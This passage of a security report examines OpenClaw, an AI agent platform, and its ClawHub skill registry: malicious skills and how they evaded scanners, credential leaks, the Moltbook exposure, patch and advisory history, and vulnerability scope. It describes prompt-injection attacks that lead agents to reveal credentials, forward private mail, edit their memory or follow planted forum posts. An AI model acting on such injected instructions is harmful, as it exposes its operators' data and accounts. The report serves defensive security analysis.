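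The 206 skills at the end of May can't be compared directly with Koi's 824. By then, ClawHub had removed or marked the skills from the early campaigns, so the later number covers only what remained on the site. ClawHub's "malicious" label also includes some tools that wouldn't harm the person installing them, such as a browser skill that its author advertised as a way around CAPTCHAs and bot detection.

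These counts do not measure how many people lost data. Most of the unaltered ClawHub skills in the VeriGrey tests had no harmful effect, but a person who pastes the command into a terminal gets infected even if the model would refuse to run it.

### The cases reported in June

After the February reports, ClawHub began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 antivirus engines. It also introduced its own reviewer, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills marked as malicious. Unit 42 looked for skills that had got past these checks between February and May and found five. Fadilpašić (2026) reported the findings on June 25 in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

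Money-radar was one of the five. Two others, published by the same author on May 17, posed as assistants for TradingView, a stock-charting service. They copied the ClawHavoc method of using a fake prerequisite and a page on a text-sharing site. Only the server and the data-stealing Mac malware were new. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two and gave no verdict on the other, although more than 300 known malicious skills had used the same trick.

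In the fourth skill, omnicogg, the attacker put the AMOS download at the start of a README file and added 22 MB of meaningless characters after it. Many scanners skip very large files, which explains why VirusTotal reported the skill as clean. But ClawHub still offered omnicogg in mid-May, even though another security company, JFrog, had publicly described it in March.

The fifth skill, letssendit, recruited agents into a cryptocurrency scheme. Agents that installed it paid into a wallet that the skill's author controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the author would buy a new token at the lowest price before giving the agents any, and then launch it publicly. Outside buyers might mistake the agents' activity for real demand, which would let the author sell at a profit. The likely victims included people who had never used OpenClaw.

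OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. Five cases are too few to estimate how much the screening missed, but new skills were still sending traffic to one of the servers from the February campaign more than three months after researchers published its address.

### Careless skills

A skill can also leak passwords because its author made a mistake. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish accidental leaks from malicious ones in a random sample of 17,022 skills. The sample came from SkillsMP, a different marketplace, so the paper's percentages may not hold for ClawHub.

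The researchers first searched the instructions and code for risky handling of credentials, which left 3,156 skills. They ran each of these in a container with fake passwords and keys, three times on a normal task and three times with a prompt injection in the material it processed. Three reviewers then compared the behavior of the 1,427 most suspicious skills with what their developers had promised. They concluded that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials. They judged 437 of these careless and 83 malicious.

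The most common mistake was debug logging, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. Programmers often make a script print a value, such as a login token, to check that it works, and then forget to remove the line. This does little harm on the programmer's screen, but an agent adds the script's output to the model's context, and an attacker can then use an injection to make the model reveal it.

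Chen and colleagues count about 90% of the 520 skills as exploitable in normal use. In most cases, though, the credential had only reached the agent's context, so an attacker would still need a prompt injection or access to the conversation to extract it.

Another 107 skills contained the author's own keys or passwords in their files. This puts the author at risk first, because anyone who opens the folder can use them. The project histories of 72% of these skills showed signs of AI-assisted programming, but this may only reflect how most people write skills now, since there is no comparable figure for skills that don't leak. Many such keys may not work. Holzbauer and colleagues tested the credentials they found in a much larger collection of 238,180 skills, and only 12 worked.

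Authors fixed 91.6% of the cases of embedded credentials after the researchers reported them, but the credentials remained in more than 50 copies of the projects. An author who leaks a key has to revoke it, because deleting it from the original project doesn't remove it from the copies. Malicious code also spreads through copies. The researchers traced one attacker's payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

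The two groups aren't always easy to tell apart. One of the 83 malicious skills is called badguy1 and combines five kinds of attack in one script, which looks more like a demonstration than an attempt to fool anybody. Koc and colleagues also describe a skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer that controls Roku televisions. ClawHub marked it as suspicious because it could also take commands through Telegram, which the maintainer had not properly disclosed. The Telegram function was genuine, but operators who didn't know about it couldn't protect it.

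### What the Monash study measured

Xiong and Zhang, of Monash University in Australia, studied whether anyone could keep up with ClawHub's growth. They found 33,399 listings in March 2026 and 65,175 in June, an increase of 95% in 91 days. They reconstructed part of the March figure because the June collection had overwritten some of the data, but four ways of counting gave nearly the same growth. Of the June listings, 63% dated from March and April. By July 14 the total had risen only to 68,096.

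Half of the June listings had 515 downloads or fewer, while the top tenth received 47% of all downloads. Only 1.72% of the listings had a comment, and 77.86% had neither a comment nor a star. A star doesn't show that anyone has read the skill, so the share that users had examined was probably lower than the 22.14% with a comment or a star.

None of the seven simple facts tested about a skill, such as its downloads, stars or number of versions, consistently predicted whether it would stay on ClawHub. In the March data, skills with more downloads were more likely to disappear. In the full June data they were more likely to stay, but among the older skills in that data they were again more likely to disappear. Skills disappear for many reasons, so these results don't measure safety, but they give operators little reason to treat a high download count as a recommendation.

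Of the 64,324 skills with readable text, 85.06% showed evidence of at least one privileged capability, such as running commands, using the network or reading credentials. Evidence of running commands appeared in 58%, and a quarter showed evidence of four or more capabilities.

This measure is loose. Xiong and Zhang's rules looked for declared permissions or certain patterns in the text, and nearly all the matches came from the patterns. A web address could count as evidence of network access, so the 85% includes many harmless skills that merely mention a capability. Skills without any feedback showed slightly fewer capabilities on average than the others, but 42,160 of them showed at least one and had no public sign that anybody had checked them.

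Automated scanners are supposed to make up for this lack of human attention. The study compared a scanner based on a language model, a static analysis scanner that searches text and code for dangerous patterns, and VirusTotal. All three had given a clear result for 61,990 listings. All three passed 37,842 of these and flagged 446. Their results differed for the remaining 23,702, or 38%.

Because the scanners disagreed, the researchers compared their results with human judgment to see which was right. To ensure that the reviewers and the scanners had looked at identical files, they used only the 276 skills whose files all matched copies in an archive from March. Two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 of these skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 flags. The researchers weighted the results to represent all 276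 skills.

| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' flags that it caught | Share of its own flags that the reviewers shared |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |

These rates describe only 276 skills, not ClawHub as a whole. Every skill in the pool had kept the same version since March or earlier, so the pool excludes newer and recently updated skills. The sample is also small, so even within this pool the true figure for the language model could plausibly lie anywhere from 53% to 70%.

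The reviewers flagged a skill if they saw a definite concern that a person should look into, such as one about privacy or money, so VirusTotal's 25% is not a detection rate for malicious skills. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware and would miss most of these concerns even if it worked perfectly.

The published rates imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills, including about 37, or 24%, of the skills that no scanner had flagged. All three scanners together therefore caught about 65% of the skills the reviewers would have flagged, only slightly more than the language model alone. Combining the scanners also produced more false alarms, since the reviewers agreed with only about 57% of the combined flags.

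Koc and colleagues explain this kind of disagreement more favorably, arguing that scanners overlap so little because each examines a different part of a skill. Their data support this for malware. Of the 206 skills that a language model labeled "malicious", VirusTotal flagged 150, while SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that checks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 14. Of the skills labeled "suspicious", SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. However, the model was given the scanners' results, so its labels can't show whether either scanner was right.

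Together, the two studies suggest keeping VirusTotal to detect known malware. It adds little to a language model's review on the broader question of whether a skill needs a closer look.

### False alarms

If more than a third of the skills on ClawHub are flagged as suspicious, either the registry has a serious security problem or many of the flags are wrong. Holzbauer and colleagues looked for false alarms by examining the projects that skills came from. For example, a skill that reads passwords looks alarming on its own but makes sense as part of a password manager.

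Researchers sampled 3,000 skills that two scanners had both rated as risky, together with their GitHub repositories, and were able to download 2,887. They used a language model to compare each skill with the project's description and some of its code, and combined this with facts such as the project's age and activity. Only 15 skills, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious.

The result is good evidence that scanners flag too many skills when they check each one in isolation, but it is not direct evidence about ClawHub. The researchers left ClawHub's skills out of this step because there was no GitHub project to compare them with. The high flag rate of 46.8% and the low rate of 0.52% therefore describe different groups of skills.

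The method can also miss attacks. An attacker can write a convincing project description, as the ClawHavoc group did for its skills. The language model also received at most three code files per project, with 100 lines from each. Two reviewers checked 18 projects by hand and found all of them benign, but with so few checks, the true share of bad projects could still be as high as 15%.

The Monash reviewers, who would have flagged about 39% of their pool, were asking whether a skill deserved a closer look, while Holzbauer and colleagues were asking whether its whole project seemed suspicious. A careless skill in an honest project would count as a correct flag in the first study and a false alarm in the second, so the 39% figure doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that most flags are false. ClawHub's "suspicious" label is closer to the Monash standard. Koc and colleagues define it as advice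 to review a skill before trusting it, not as an accusation.

### How ClawHub moderates skills

In a blog post with figures up to April 30, 2026, OpenClaw reported that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in the past month. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills had been automatically flagged as "suspicious" by mistake.

Roughly two thirds of the closed issues concerned the scanners' own mistakes, and handling them took time away from looking for malicious skills. This share is not the scanners' error rate, because about 25,500 skills had the label a month later and many of their authors probably never noticed it or never appealed.

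According to OpenClaw's documentation, an author who disagrees with a flag can request a new scan with one command and may be able to submit an appeal explaining what has changed. Users with an account can report a listing for reasons such as impersonation, suspicious installation steps or undeclared permissions. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that moderators can hide a listing while they review it or hold back an author's future uploads.

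ClawHub automates some of its enforcement. It checks publishers every day for signs of abuse and warns those above a threshold. If a publisher is still above the threshold at the first scan after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may ban the account without a person deciding. Weaker signals can't trigger an automatic ban.

OpenClaw asks people who find a flaw in somebody else's skill to report it to the publisher, and reserves its own security advisories for flaws in ClawHub itself. This division is reasonable for a registry with tens of thousands of authors, but if a carelessly written skill's author has lost interest, nobody is responsible for fixing it. ClawHub doesn't repair skills and can only warn people or hide the listing.

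The warnings can be specific. In May, ClawHub (2026) marked a skill for managing ClawHub accounts "Review" because one of its test scripts could actually publish a skill. The audit advised users not to run that script but to use the search functions freely. ClawScan found the problem by reading the skill's files. It doesn't run the skills it reviews, so it can't observe what they do. Koc and colleagues consider running each skill in a sandbox the most accurate check, but expensive for a whole registry.

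On June 1, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does. OpenClaw has also released ClawScan, a separate tool that combines several scanners with a judge, usually a language model. Its description on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software written in Go, cites the study by Koc and colleagues as evidence that this combination works better than any single scanner. The study doesn't establish that, because it measured how often scanners agreed, not how often they were correct.

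Outsiders have lost some of their ability to check ClawHub. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and that listing pages stopped showing the text of comments and now show only how many there are. Users can therefore no longer read warnings from others there.

### Risks from services around the agent

A registry can put its users at risk even when the skills on it are harmless. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, two other marketplaces, download skills from their authors' GitHub repositories. If an author changes their account name, a stranger may be able to register the old one and put a different skill at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills in seven repositories that could be taken over this way. ClawHub prevents this by storing the files itself, but its programming interface revealed the email addresses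 behind publishers' GitHub accounts, which the website didn't show.

A much larger exposure happened at Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, and they visit the forum about every half hour to read and post. Schlicht had an AI assistant write all the code. Three days after the launch, 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline temporarily and replaced every agent's access key.

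In February, researchers at the security company Wiz reported a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to its visitors' browsers. The key let anyone read and change the site's live data, including 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing from Wiz. The data showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents.

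A Moltbook token gives access to an agent's account on the forum, not to its operator's computer. The ability to change data was probably more dangerous than the stolen tokens, because an attacker could have rewritten posts that thousands of agents were about to read and delivered a prompt injection to all of them at once. The effect would have depended on each agent's model and the tools its operator had given it.

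The fault was in Moltbook's database, so neither an OpenClaw update nor a sandbox would have prevented the leak. Operators could only limit the consequences in advance, for example by using a separate agent for the forum, with its own accounts and no access to their mail or files.

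## How the pace of development affects security

AI helped write the code for both OpenClaw and Moltbook, and in spring 2026 OpenClaw's developers made hundreds of changes a day. Working this fast can introduce flaws and leave them in place, but it can also get them fixed sooner. It is hard to tell from the public records which effect is larger.

### How fast the code changed

Xiong and Zhang counted 2,151 commits (recorded changes to the code) to OpenClaw in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June. May averaged 543 a day, nearly eight times December's rate. Pull requests, which are proposed changes that a maintainer can accept or reject, peaked in March. Contributors opened 16,859 of them that month, or 544 a day, along with 11,211 issues (mostly bug reports and requests). March accounted for almost a third of the pull requests that Xiong and Zhang could retrieve up to mid-July.

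OpenClaw also released new versions quickly. Security records list at least seven versions from 2026.3.11 to 2026.3.31. The last part of the version number seems to have roughly matched the day of the month at the time. The release notes for 2026.2.24 list more than 70 fixes, at least 15 of them for security. Releases were still large in September, when OpenClaw counted 1,245 pull requests from 232 contributors in version 2026.9.2.

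It is unclear how much of this code AI wrote. SecDim, a company that teaches secure coding, describes the codebase in *Dangerous by Default* (2026) as "vibe coded", which usually means that people accept code from an AI model without reading it closely. It also notes that the maintainers openly invite AI-generated contributions. The reference list of *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the practice, includes a social media thread defending an OpenClaw workflow with about 100 continuously running instances of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These agents can also test and review code, so their number doesn't show how much of the code AI wrote, but they help explain how a volunteer project could produce 543 commits a day.

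### Less time to review each change

If OpenClaw's maintainers had spent ten minutes on each pull request in March, they would have needed about 90 hours a day, or eleven people reviewing full-time, seven days a week. Most of the maintainers have other jobs. They could probably reject many requests at a glance, but ten minutes is very little time to review a change to the code that controls who may give the agent orders.

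The early flaws in the messaging connections suggest that more review would have helped. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the fixes for the flaws they examined consisted mostly of deleting code, such as the lines that compared a sender's display name with the allowlist. The messaging services document which identifiers users can change, so a reviewer who had asked whether senders could change their display names would probably have caught the mistake.

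The sandbox needed much more work. The fix that made OpenClaw check which folders a container could share added 691 lines and removed six, because almost no protection had existed there before. Suwansathit and colleagues see this as typical of a component that developers got working first and secured later.

### New integrations and familiar errors

Each new integration gives developers another chance to repeat a mistake they have already fixed elsewhere. OpenClaw stopped accepting changeable Telegram usernames in February. At the end of March, it added a connection to QQ, a Chinese messaging service, in version 2026.3.31.

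The new QQ connection soon had access-control flaws of its own. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53833* (2026) describes a command that let senders change one of the connection's settings even if the operator had not listed them individually. OpenClaw fixed this in 2026.4.29. A month later, Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026052919* (2026) reported that QQ users could also run administrator commands from accounts or chats that OpenClaw should have blocked. In both cases, OpenClaw failed to check whether the sender was allowed to use a particular command, whereas in the Telegram error it relied on the wrong identifier.

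Developers can also introduce new flaws into older integrations. The security tracker of NixOS, a version of Linux, lists a flaw that let the ID of a WhatsApp group satisfy an allowlist for senders with elevated permissions. The flaw affected versions from 2026.3.22 until 2026.6.6, so developers probably introduced it in March, after weeks of advisories about faulty allowlists. It stayed in the code for about eleven weeks.

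### An incomplete fix

CVE-2026-41404 shows how developers can fix a fault in one part of the code and leave it in another. Several kinds of connection to the gateway could simply claim administrator permissions. The maintainers had to fix this fault at least four times.

| First fixed version | Who could keep administrator rights they had claimed | CVE |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.3.12 | Programs that used the shared token or password without a registered device | CVE-2026-22172 |
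| 2026.3.22 | Dashboard sessions behind a trusted proxy, without a registered device | CVE-2026-35638 |
| 2026.3.31 | Other programs behind a trusted proxy | CVE-2026-41404 |
| 2026.5.18 | Dashboard sessions behind a trusted proxy, before the gateway had approved their permissions | CVE-2026-53821 |

OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) describes a March 22 fix that removed the claimed permissions from dashboard sessions behind a trusted proxy, which logs users in for the gateway. Other programs connecting through the same proxy could still keep their claimed permissions in version 2026.3.28, according to OSV's *GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc* (2026), whose title calls the earlier fix incomplete. A developer wrote the missing part on March 30, and it came out in version 2026.3.31.

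Seven weeks later, the maintainers fixed the dashboard again. GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026) reports that the gateway accepted the permissions a session claimed before comparing them with those it had approved.

A February change may have contributed to these flaws. Some people behind trusted proxies were getting false errors about device pairing, so OpenClaw 2026.2.24 let their dashboard sessions skip pairing if the sessions had no device identity. The advisories don't name this change as the cause, but two of them concern this kind of session.

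The proxy flaws mattered mainly to teams, because people who run an agent on a laptop rarely put a proxy in front of it. An attacker also needed an account that the proxy accepted. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41404* (2026) lists a severity score of 8.8. In late April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

As with the allowlists, Suwansathit and colleagues blame such repetition on separate parts of the code each deciding whom to trust. A single function that assigned permissions to every connection would have been harder to fix only partially, but developers would have had to reorganize the gateway to create it. Adding another check is much quicker, which matters when new reports arrive every day.

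Lists of forbidden items also lead to repeated fixes, because they work only if developers think of every dangerous item. In February, OpenClaw began removing some dangerous environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits when it starts. The release notes for 2026.3.31 include three separate entries about blocking more of them, including settings that could redirect network traffic or make a program download packages from the wrong server.

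SecDim makes a related criticism of the fix for CVE-2026-27001. OpenClaw had inserted the name of its working folder into the system prompt, so an attacker who could choose the name could use line breaks to make part of it look like a separate instruction. The patch removes line breaks and similar characters. SecDim objects that a folder name shouldn't be in the prompt at all and that OpenClaw should pass it as structured data. This is a good solution if the model doesn't need the name. If it does, the name still has to enter the context, where ordinary words can form an instruction even without line breaks.

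Incomplete fixes are common in other software too. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) reports that many entries in the US vulnerability database link to several patches for one CVE. *x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,159 working exploits for packages on the npm registry, which also carries OpenClaw. It found two packages whose latest versions were still exploitable, although advisories listed them as fixed. Patches that blocked the tested exploits could still have left variants open. These comparisons don't show whether OpenClaw's fixes fail unusually often, especially since most of the packages are far smaller than OpenClaw. The median package with a flaw reported in 2026 had about 6,100 lines of code.

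### Updates that break installations

A fix protects only the operators who install it, and they have reason to hesitate if updates keep breaking their setups. The release notes for the first test version of 2026.3.31 list six breaking changes, which can stop an existing setup from working. For example, some plugins would no longer install without a special override, and connected phones and computers needed a further approval before the agent could use them.

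One of the six made OpenClaw start rejecting configurations that combined a trusted proxy with a shared token. The people who most needed the fix for CVE-2026-41404 therefore risked having their gateway reject its configuration after the update.

The same notes describe fixes for problems that earlier changes had caused. A recent tightening of permissions had stopped some programs from using the gateway, so OpenClaw restored their default permissions. During updates, the software had also been writing settings that later failed its own checks. An operator who depends on an agent for a job every morning could sensibly wait a week before updating to see what breaks, but would stay exposed to the published flaws in the meantime.

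Some of the disruption was deliberate. In a blog post from spring 2026, OpenClaw acknowledges that it removed features and accepted faults in ordinary single-user setups to close security holes that mostly affected shared ones. It says the team "shipped fast even when fast hurt". Slower releases would have broken fewer things at once but left the holes open longer.

### What the advisory rate measures

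Suwansathit and colleagues divide OpenClaw's first 470 advisories into three waves. The first was a coordinated audit, and the second began before the maintainers had finished merging the patches from that audit. The project had published 602 advisories by May 15, and its own list had 647 on August 27.

| Period in 2026 | Days | New advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
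| February 17 to 28 | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |
| April 16 to May 15 | 30 | 132 | 4.4 |
| May 16 to August 27 | 104 | 45 | 0.4 |

The last two rows combine counts that different people collected, so a few advisories may be missing or in the wrong row. Still, the rate of advisories clearly doesn't follow the speed of development. Advisories peaked in late February, pull requests in March and commits in May. In the first half of May, developers were probably changing the code faster than ever, while advisories appeared at about a third of the February rate.

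A flaw becomes an advisory only after somebody looks for it, reports it and persuades the maintainers to publish it. The rate of advisories therefore depends heavily on how many people are looking, and a few people can make a large difference. In OpenClaw's notes for 2026.2.24, the maintainers thank one person in connection with eleven changes. The low rate over the summer could mean that the code had improved, that the flaws that were easy to find were gone, or that researchers had moved on to other projects.

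Measuring how many flaws the fast pace caused would require tracing each flaw to the commit that introduced it. The OSV records for the proxy flaws of March 22 and 31 list the first affected version as unknown. Without knowing when the flaws were introduced, nobody can tell whether February's 150 advisories came from rushed work that month or from code already present in December.

SecDim nevertheless uses the rate to compare OpenClaw with two other popular AI projects, LangChain (a toolkit for building AI applications) and Ollama (which runs language models on a user's own computer). It counts 104 OpenClaw vulnerabilities in the 18 days from February 2 to 19, compared with about 20 CVEs for LangChain since October 2022 and about 15 for Ollama since November 2023. SecDim calculates that LangChain's monthly rate is less than 0.5% of OpenClaw's. It argues that the difference is not just due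 to OpenClaw attracting more researchers, because LangChain also grew very fast.

The comparison has several problems:

- It sets OpenClaw's advisories against the other projects' CVEs, although many advisories never receive a CVE. SecDim's own table gives OpenClaw 28 CVEs. If these date from the same 18 days, the gap shrinks from a factor of 200 to about 55.
- It compares less than three weeks, during and just after a coordinated audit, with averages over more than two years.
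- Rapid growth in users doesn't guarantee equal scrutiny. LangChain became popular in 2023, before AI agents could search for flaws as Ethiack's did in January 2026.
- Projects differ in what they publish, as Hermes Agent's empty advisory list shows.

SecDim has a better argument about consequences. Ollama has no function for running arbitrary commands, so SecDim considers a stolen model or a crash the worst result of an attack on it. LangChain's most serious flaws were in optional features. A flaw in OpenClaw can give an attacker a command line on a computer logged in to the operator's accounts. This difference in consequences would exist even if all three projects had the same number of flaws, but it results from OpenClaw's purpose and is little evidence of how fast its developers work. A fairer test of pace would compare OpenClaw with another personal agent that researchers had examined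 equally closely.

### What automated scanners caught

When a project changes too fast for people to read all its code, software can check the code instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested two widely used static analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, on OpenClaw's past flaws.

The University at Buffalo team started with the 602 advisories published by May 15. For each one, they looked for the commit that fixed the flaw and retrieved the affected files as they were just before that commit. This worked for 446 advisories, which became a test set called OpenClawBench. A third of these flaws were rated high or critical. The researchers also wrote 47 Semgrep rules and 30 CodeQL queries, using only the 229 advisories from before April 1. They then ran everything on the 217 later ones.

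| Scanner | Later flaws detected with standard rules | With the new rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

With standard rules, the two tools together detected 68 of the flaws, or 31.3%. Zhang and colleagues explain that these rules target typical website code, whereas OpenClaw's flaws often involve tasks such as loading skills, passing on tool calls or following links between files. Semgrep detected none of the 15 flaws involving symbolic links with its standard rules, but 13 with the new rules.

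The standard rules may be somewhat better than this test suggests. If OpenClaw's developers were already using similar tools, the flaws those tools caught before release never became advisories, so they aren't in the test set.

The new rules worked about as well on later flaws as on the ones the researchers had learned from, which suggests that OpenClaw's developers kept making the same kinds of mistake. But a tool got credit for any warning in a file that the fix had changed, even a warning about something else, so rules that produce many warnings would succeed fairly often by luck.

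With the new rules, Semgrep gave 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756 when the researchers ran them on OpenClaw's full code from June 5. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each tool, and only three in each sample correctly matched the pattern that the rule was meant to find. At ten minutes per warning, one person would need more than 14 weeks to work through Semgrep's list, and the code would have changed thousands of times by then.

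All six correct warnings came from narrow rules, while the rules that fired most often produced no correct ones. A fast-moving project could therefore run only the narrow rules, and only on the code each pull request changes. This wouldn't do much to catch incomplete lists of forbidden items, which were among the hardest flaws to detect. Even with the new rules, CodeQL found only half of them, because a missing entry leaves no suspicious code to match.

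### Faster repairs

OpenClaw argues that openness quickly made its software safer, because anyone could inspect the code and suggest a fix. Some repairs were very fast. The maintainers added a fix for the one-click attack of January 2026 two days after Ethiack reported it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-53856* (2026) lists a flaw in file permissions that affected version 2026.4.23 and was fixed in 2026.4.24. The missing part of the proxy fix reached users the day after a developer wrote it.

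With monthly releases, some of these flaws would have stayed in place for weeks, but maintainers working more slowly might have noticed the file permissions before releasing 2026.4.23. Rapid development shortens the time between a report and a fix, but not the time before anyone notices the flaw. The WhatsApp flaw, for example, remained through eleven weeks of it. Frequent releases are most useful when maintainers already know about a flaw and can fix it without disturbing much else. They help less with problems like the proxy permissions, where someone needed to stop and look for every other place with the same fault.

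### More controlled releases

OpenClaw has kept its fast pace but added more checks. Steinberger used to make every release alone. By spring 2026, a second employee of the foundation was helping, and each release had to follow a script, pass set checks and get a sign-off. Automated tests now run an agent through complete tasks for every pull request. Previously, somebody had to run such tests on a laptop.

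These tests mainly show that features still work, not that they are safe. The old test for Telegram usernames passed the whole time the flaw existed. A test prevents a flaw from returning only if a developer has written down what the software must refuse.

OpenClaw also scans changes before merging them, using Semgrep, CodeQL, OpenAI's Codex Security and the maintainers' own checks. The Buffalo results suggest that standard Semgrep and CodeQL rules would miss most of the flaws, so catching them depends largely on Codex Security and the maintainers' checks. The scans cover nearly all new code, since only six commits in version 2026.9.2 had not gone through a pull request.

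The maintainers have also made the core program smaller by moving functions into plugins. Operators avoid the flaws in any plugin they don't load, and a core that depends on fewer outside packages gives attackers fewer packages to tamper with. Operators who do load a plugin benefit less, because it still runs inside the gateway's process without its own sandbox. Although the QQ connection was a plugin from the start, its developers had to fix the same kinds of access error.

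## How maintainers sort reports and repair flaws

Scans and tests miss many flaws before a release, so OpenClaw's maintainers depend on outsiders to report them. In early 2026 the maintainers received about a dozen security reports a day and rejected more than half. Whether they rejected the right ones depends partly on what counts as a flaw in a program that people install so that it can run commands for them.

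### From private report to advisory

OpenClaw has an add-on that lets people phone their agent and restricts calls to a list of allowed numbers. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* describes a flaw that the security company AISLE found in this add-on in early 2026. The add-on compared only the ends of phone numbers and also accepted callers with no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools. The flaw had a severity score of 9.4.

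OpenClaw's *Security Policy* asks people who find a flaw to report it privately on GitHub, in the repository that contains the faulty code, or by email if they don't know which repository that is. It asks for eight items, including steps to reproduce the problem, a demonstration of the harm, and advice on fixing it. For the fastest handling, the reporter should also name the exact lines of code, test a current version, and explain why the report is in scope. Maintainers may close a report that lacks these details. If several people report the same flaw, maintainers may keep only the earliest good report.

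The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw and then decide whether it breaks a protection that OpenClaw is supposed to provide. The phone flaw clearly did, because the operator had set up a list of callers and the software didn't enforce it. If the maintainers accept a report, they write and test a patch, release it, and publish an advisory that credits the finder. According to the policy, if a maintainer edits an advisory from the command line without specifying a recent version of GitHub's interface, GitHub can drop the severity score while reporting a successful update.

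OpenClaw's trust page, which outlines the security program, sets these targets:

| Severity | Typical flaw | First response | Assessment | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Remote code execution, login bypass, mass data exposure | 24 hours | 48 hours | 7 days |
| High | Serious harm to a single user | 48 hours | 5 days | 30 days |
| Medium | Limited harm, under specific conditions | 5 days | 14 days | 90 days |
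| Low | Minor problems | 14 days | 30 days | Best effort |

OpenClaw also promises to acknowledge every complete report within 48 hours, which is stricter than its targets for medium and low severity. It promises to provide updates at least every 14 days and not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith.

Two cases from earlier in the year allow a rough check of these targets. The maintainers added a fix for the one-click attack two days after Ethiack reported it and released the fix two days later, well within a week. Cyera reported the Claw Chain flaws in April, and OpenClaw patched them by April 23. The patch easily met the 90-day target if the sandbox write flaw was moderate, as GitHub's advisory rates it, but may have missed the seven-day target if the flaw was critical, as Cyera scored it. Both reports came from security companies and probably got more attention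 than most. A proper check would need the arrival date of every report.

### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

The maintainers base their scope decisions on the rule that each gateway has one trusted operator, or a group whose members trust each other. Anyone who logs in to the gateway successfully counts as that operator. As a result, the policy excludes many things that an operator might call a security problem:

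- a prompt injection that doesn't get past a login, tool restriction, sandbox or command approval
- malicious text in the agent's memory files
- one user of a shared gateway reading another user's conversations
- a command that runs directly on the computer because the sandbox is off
- harm from a setting whose name labels it as dangerous
- exposure of the gateway to the public internet

Another version of the policy also covers malicious plugins. OpenClaw treats an installed plugin as trusted code, so a report must show that the plugin bypassed a protection, not just that it is malicious.

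Under this definition, the invoice email that made an agent forward an accountant's message would not lead to an advisory. The agent used a mail tool the operator had allowed, so the attack crossed no boundary that OpenClaw enforces. The maintainers do acknowledge the danger. OpenClaw's trust page lists prompt injection first among the risks of AI agents, and the policy tells readers to assume an injection can manipulate the model.

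The exclusion of memory files is harder to defend. OpenClaw's reason is that anyone who can edit these files already has the operator's trust. That is true of a person with an account on the computer, but an email from a stranger the operator never trusted can also get the agent to edit its own memory.

The May advisory about agents changing protected gateway settings was a borderline case because only the owner could reach the function involved. The maintainers accepted it anyway, and according to OSV, their patch lets the agent change only a short list of settings. An injection can therefore count as a vulnerability if it changes the gateway's settings, but not if it sends private mail to a stranger.

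OpenClaw has changed which attacks it counts as vulnerabilities. A shorter version of its policy excluded all prompt injection attacks, while the fuller version excludes only those that don't bypass any protection. GitLab lists an OpenClaw advisory about conversations leaking between users of a shared agent, although such access is expected under the policy.

### The count to April 30

In a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger reports that GitHub showed 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers had published 535 (41%) as advisories and closed 746 (57%) as invalid. The remaining 28 had neither outcome.

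The maintainers published 14 of the 109 reports marked critical and closed the other 95, or 87%. They closed 54% of the remaining 1,200 reports. Steinberger's examples of bad reports include complaints that an agent can run commands, that plugins can execute code, and that someone who already has the access token can do harm.

The policy lets maintainers close a report as invalid if it lacks a working demonstration, even if the flaw exists. The 746 may also include duplicates and accurate descriptions of attacks that the policy excludes. GitHub doesn't show rejected reports to the public, so outsiders can't tell how many belong to each group.

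The 87% may partly result from how GitHub records severity. If maintainers confirm a critical report but lower its rating to high before publishing it, the report no longer counts as critical, while a rejected report can keep the rating its author chose.

The 535 published reports are stronger evidence than the 746 rejected ones because the maintainers accepted them under their own narrow definition of a security flaw, when they had good reason to reject weak reports. A broader definition would raise the number of accepted reports, but nobody outside the project can say by how much.

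### Testing the rule on Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines the kind of shared use that OpenClaw's rule advises against. In February, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six OpenClaw agents through Discord and email, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break the agents. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, mailbox, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access, and some had administrator rights.

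The researchers improvised their attacks, and the study makes no attempt to estimate how often such attacks succeed. It shows what can happen:

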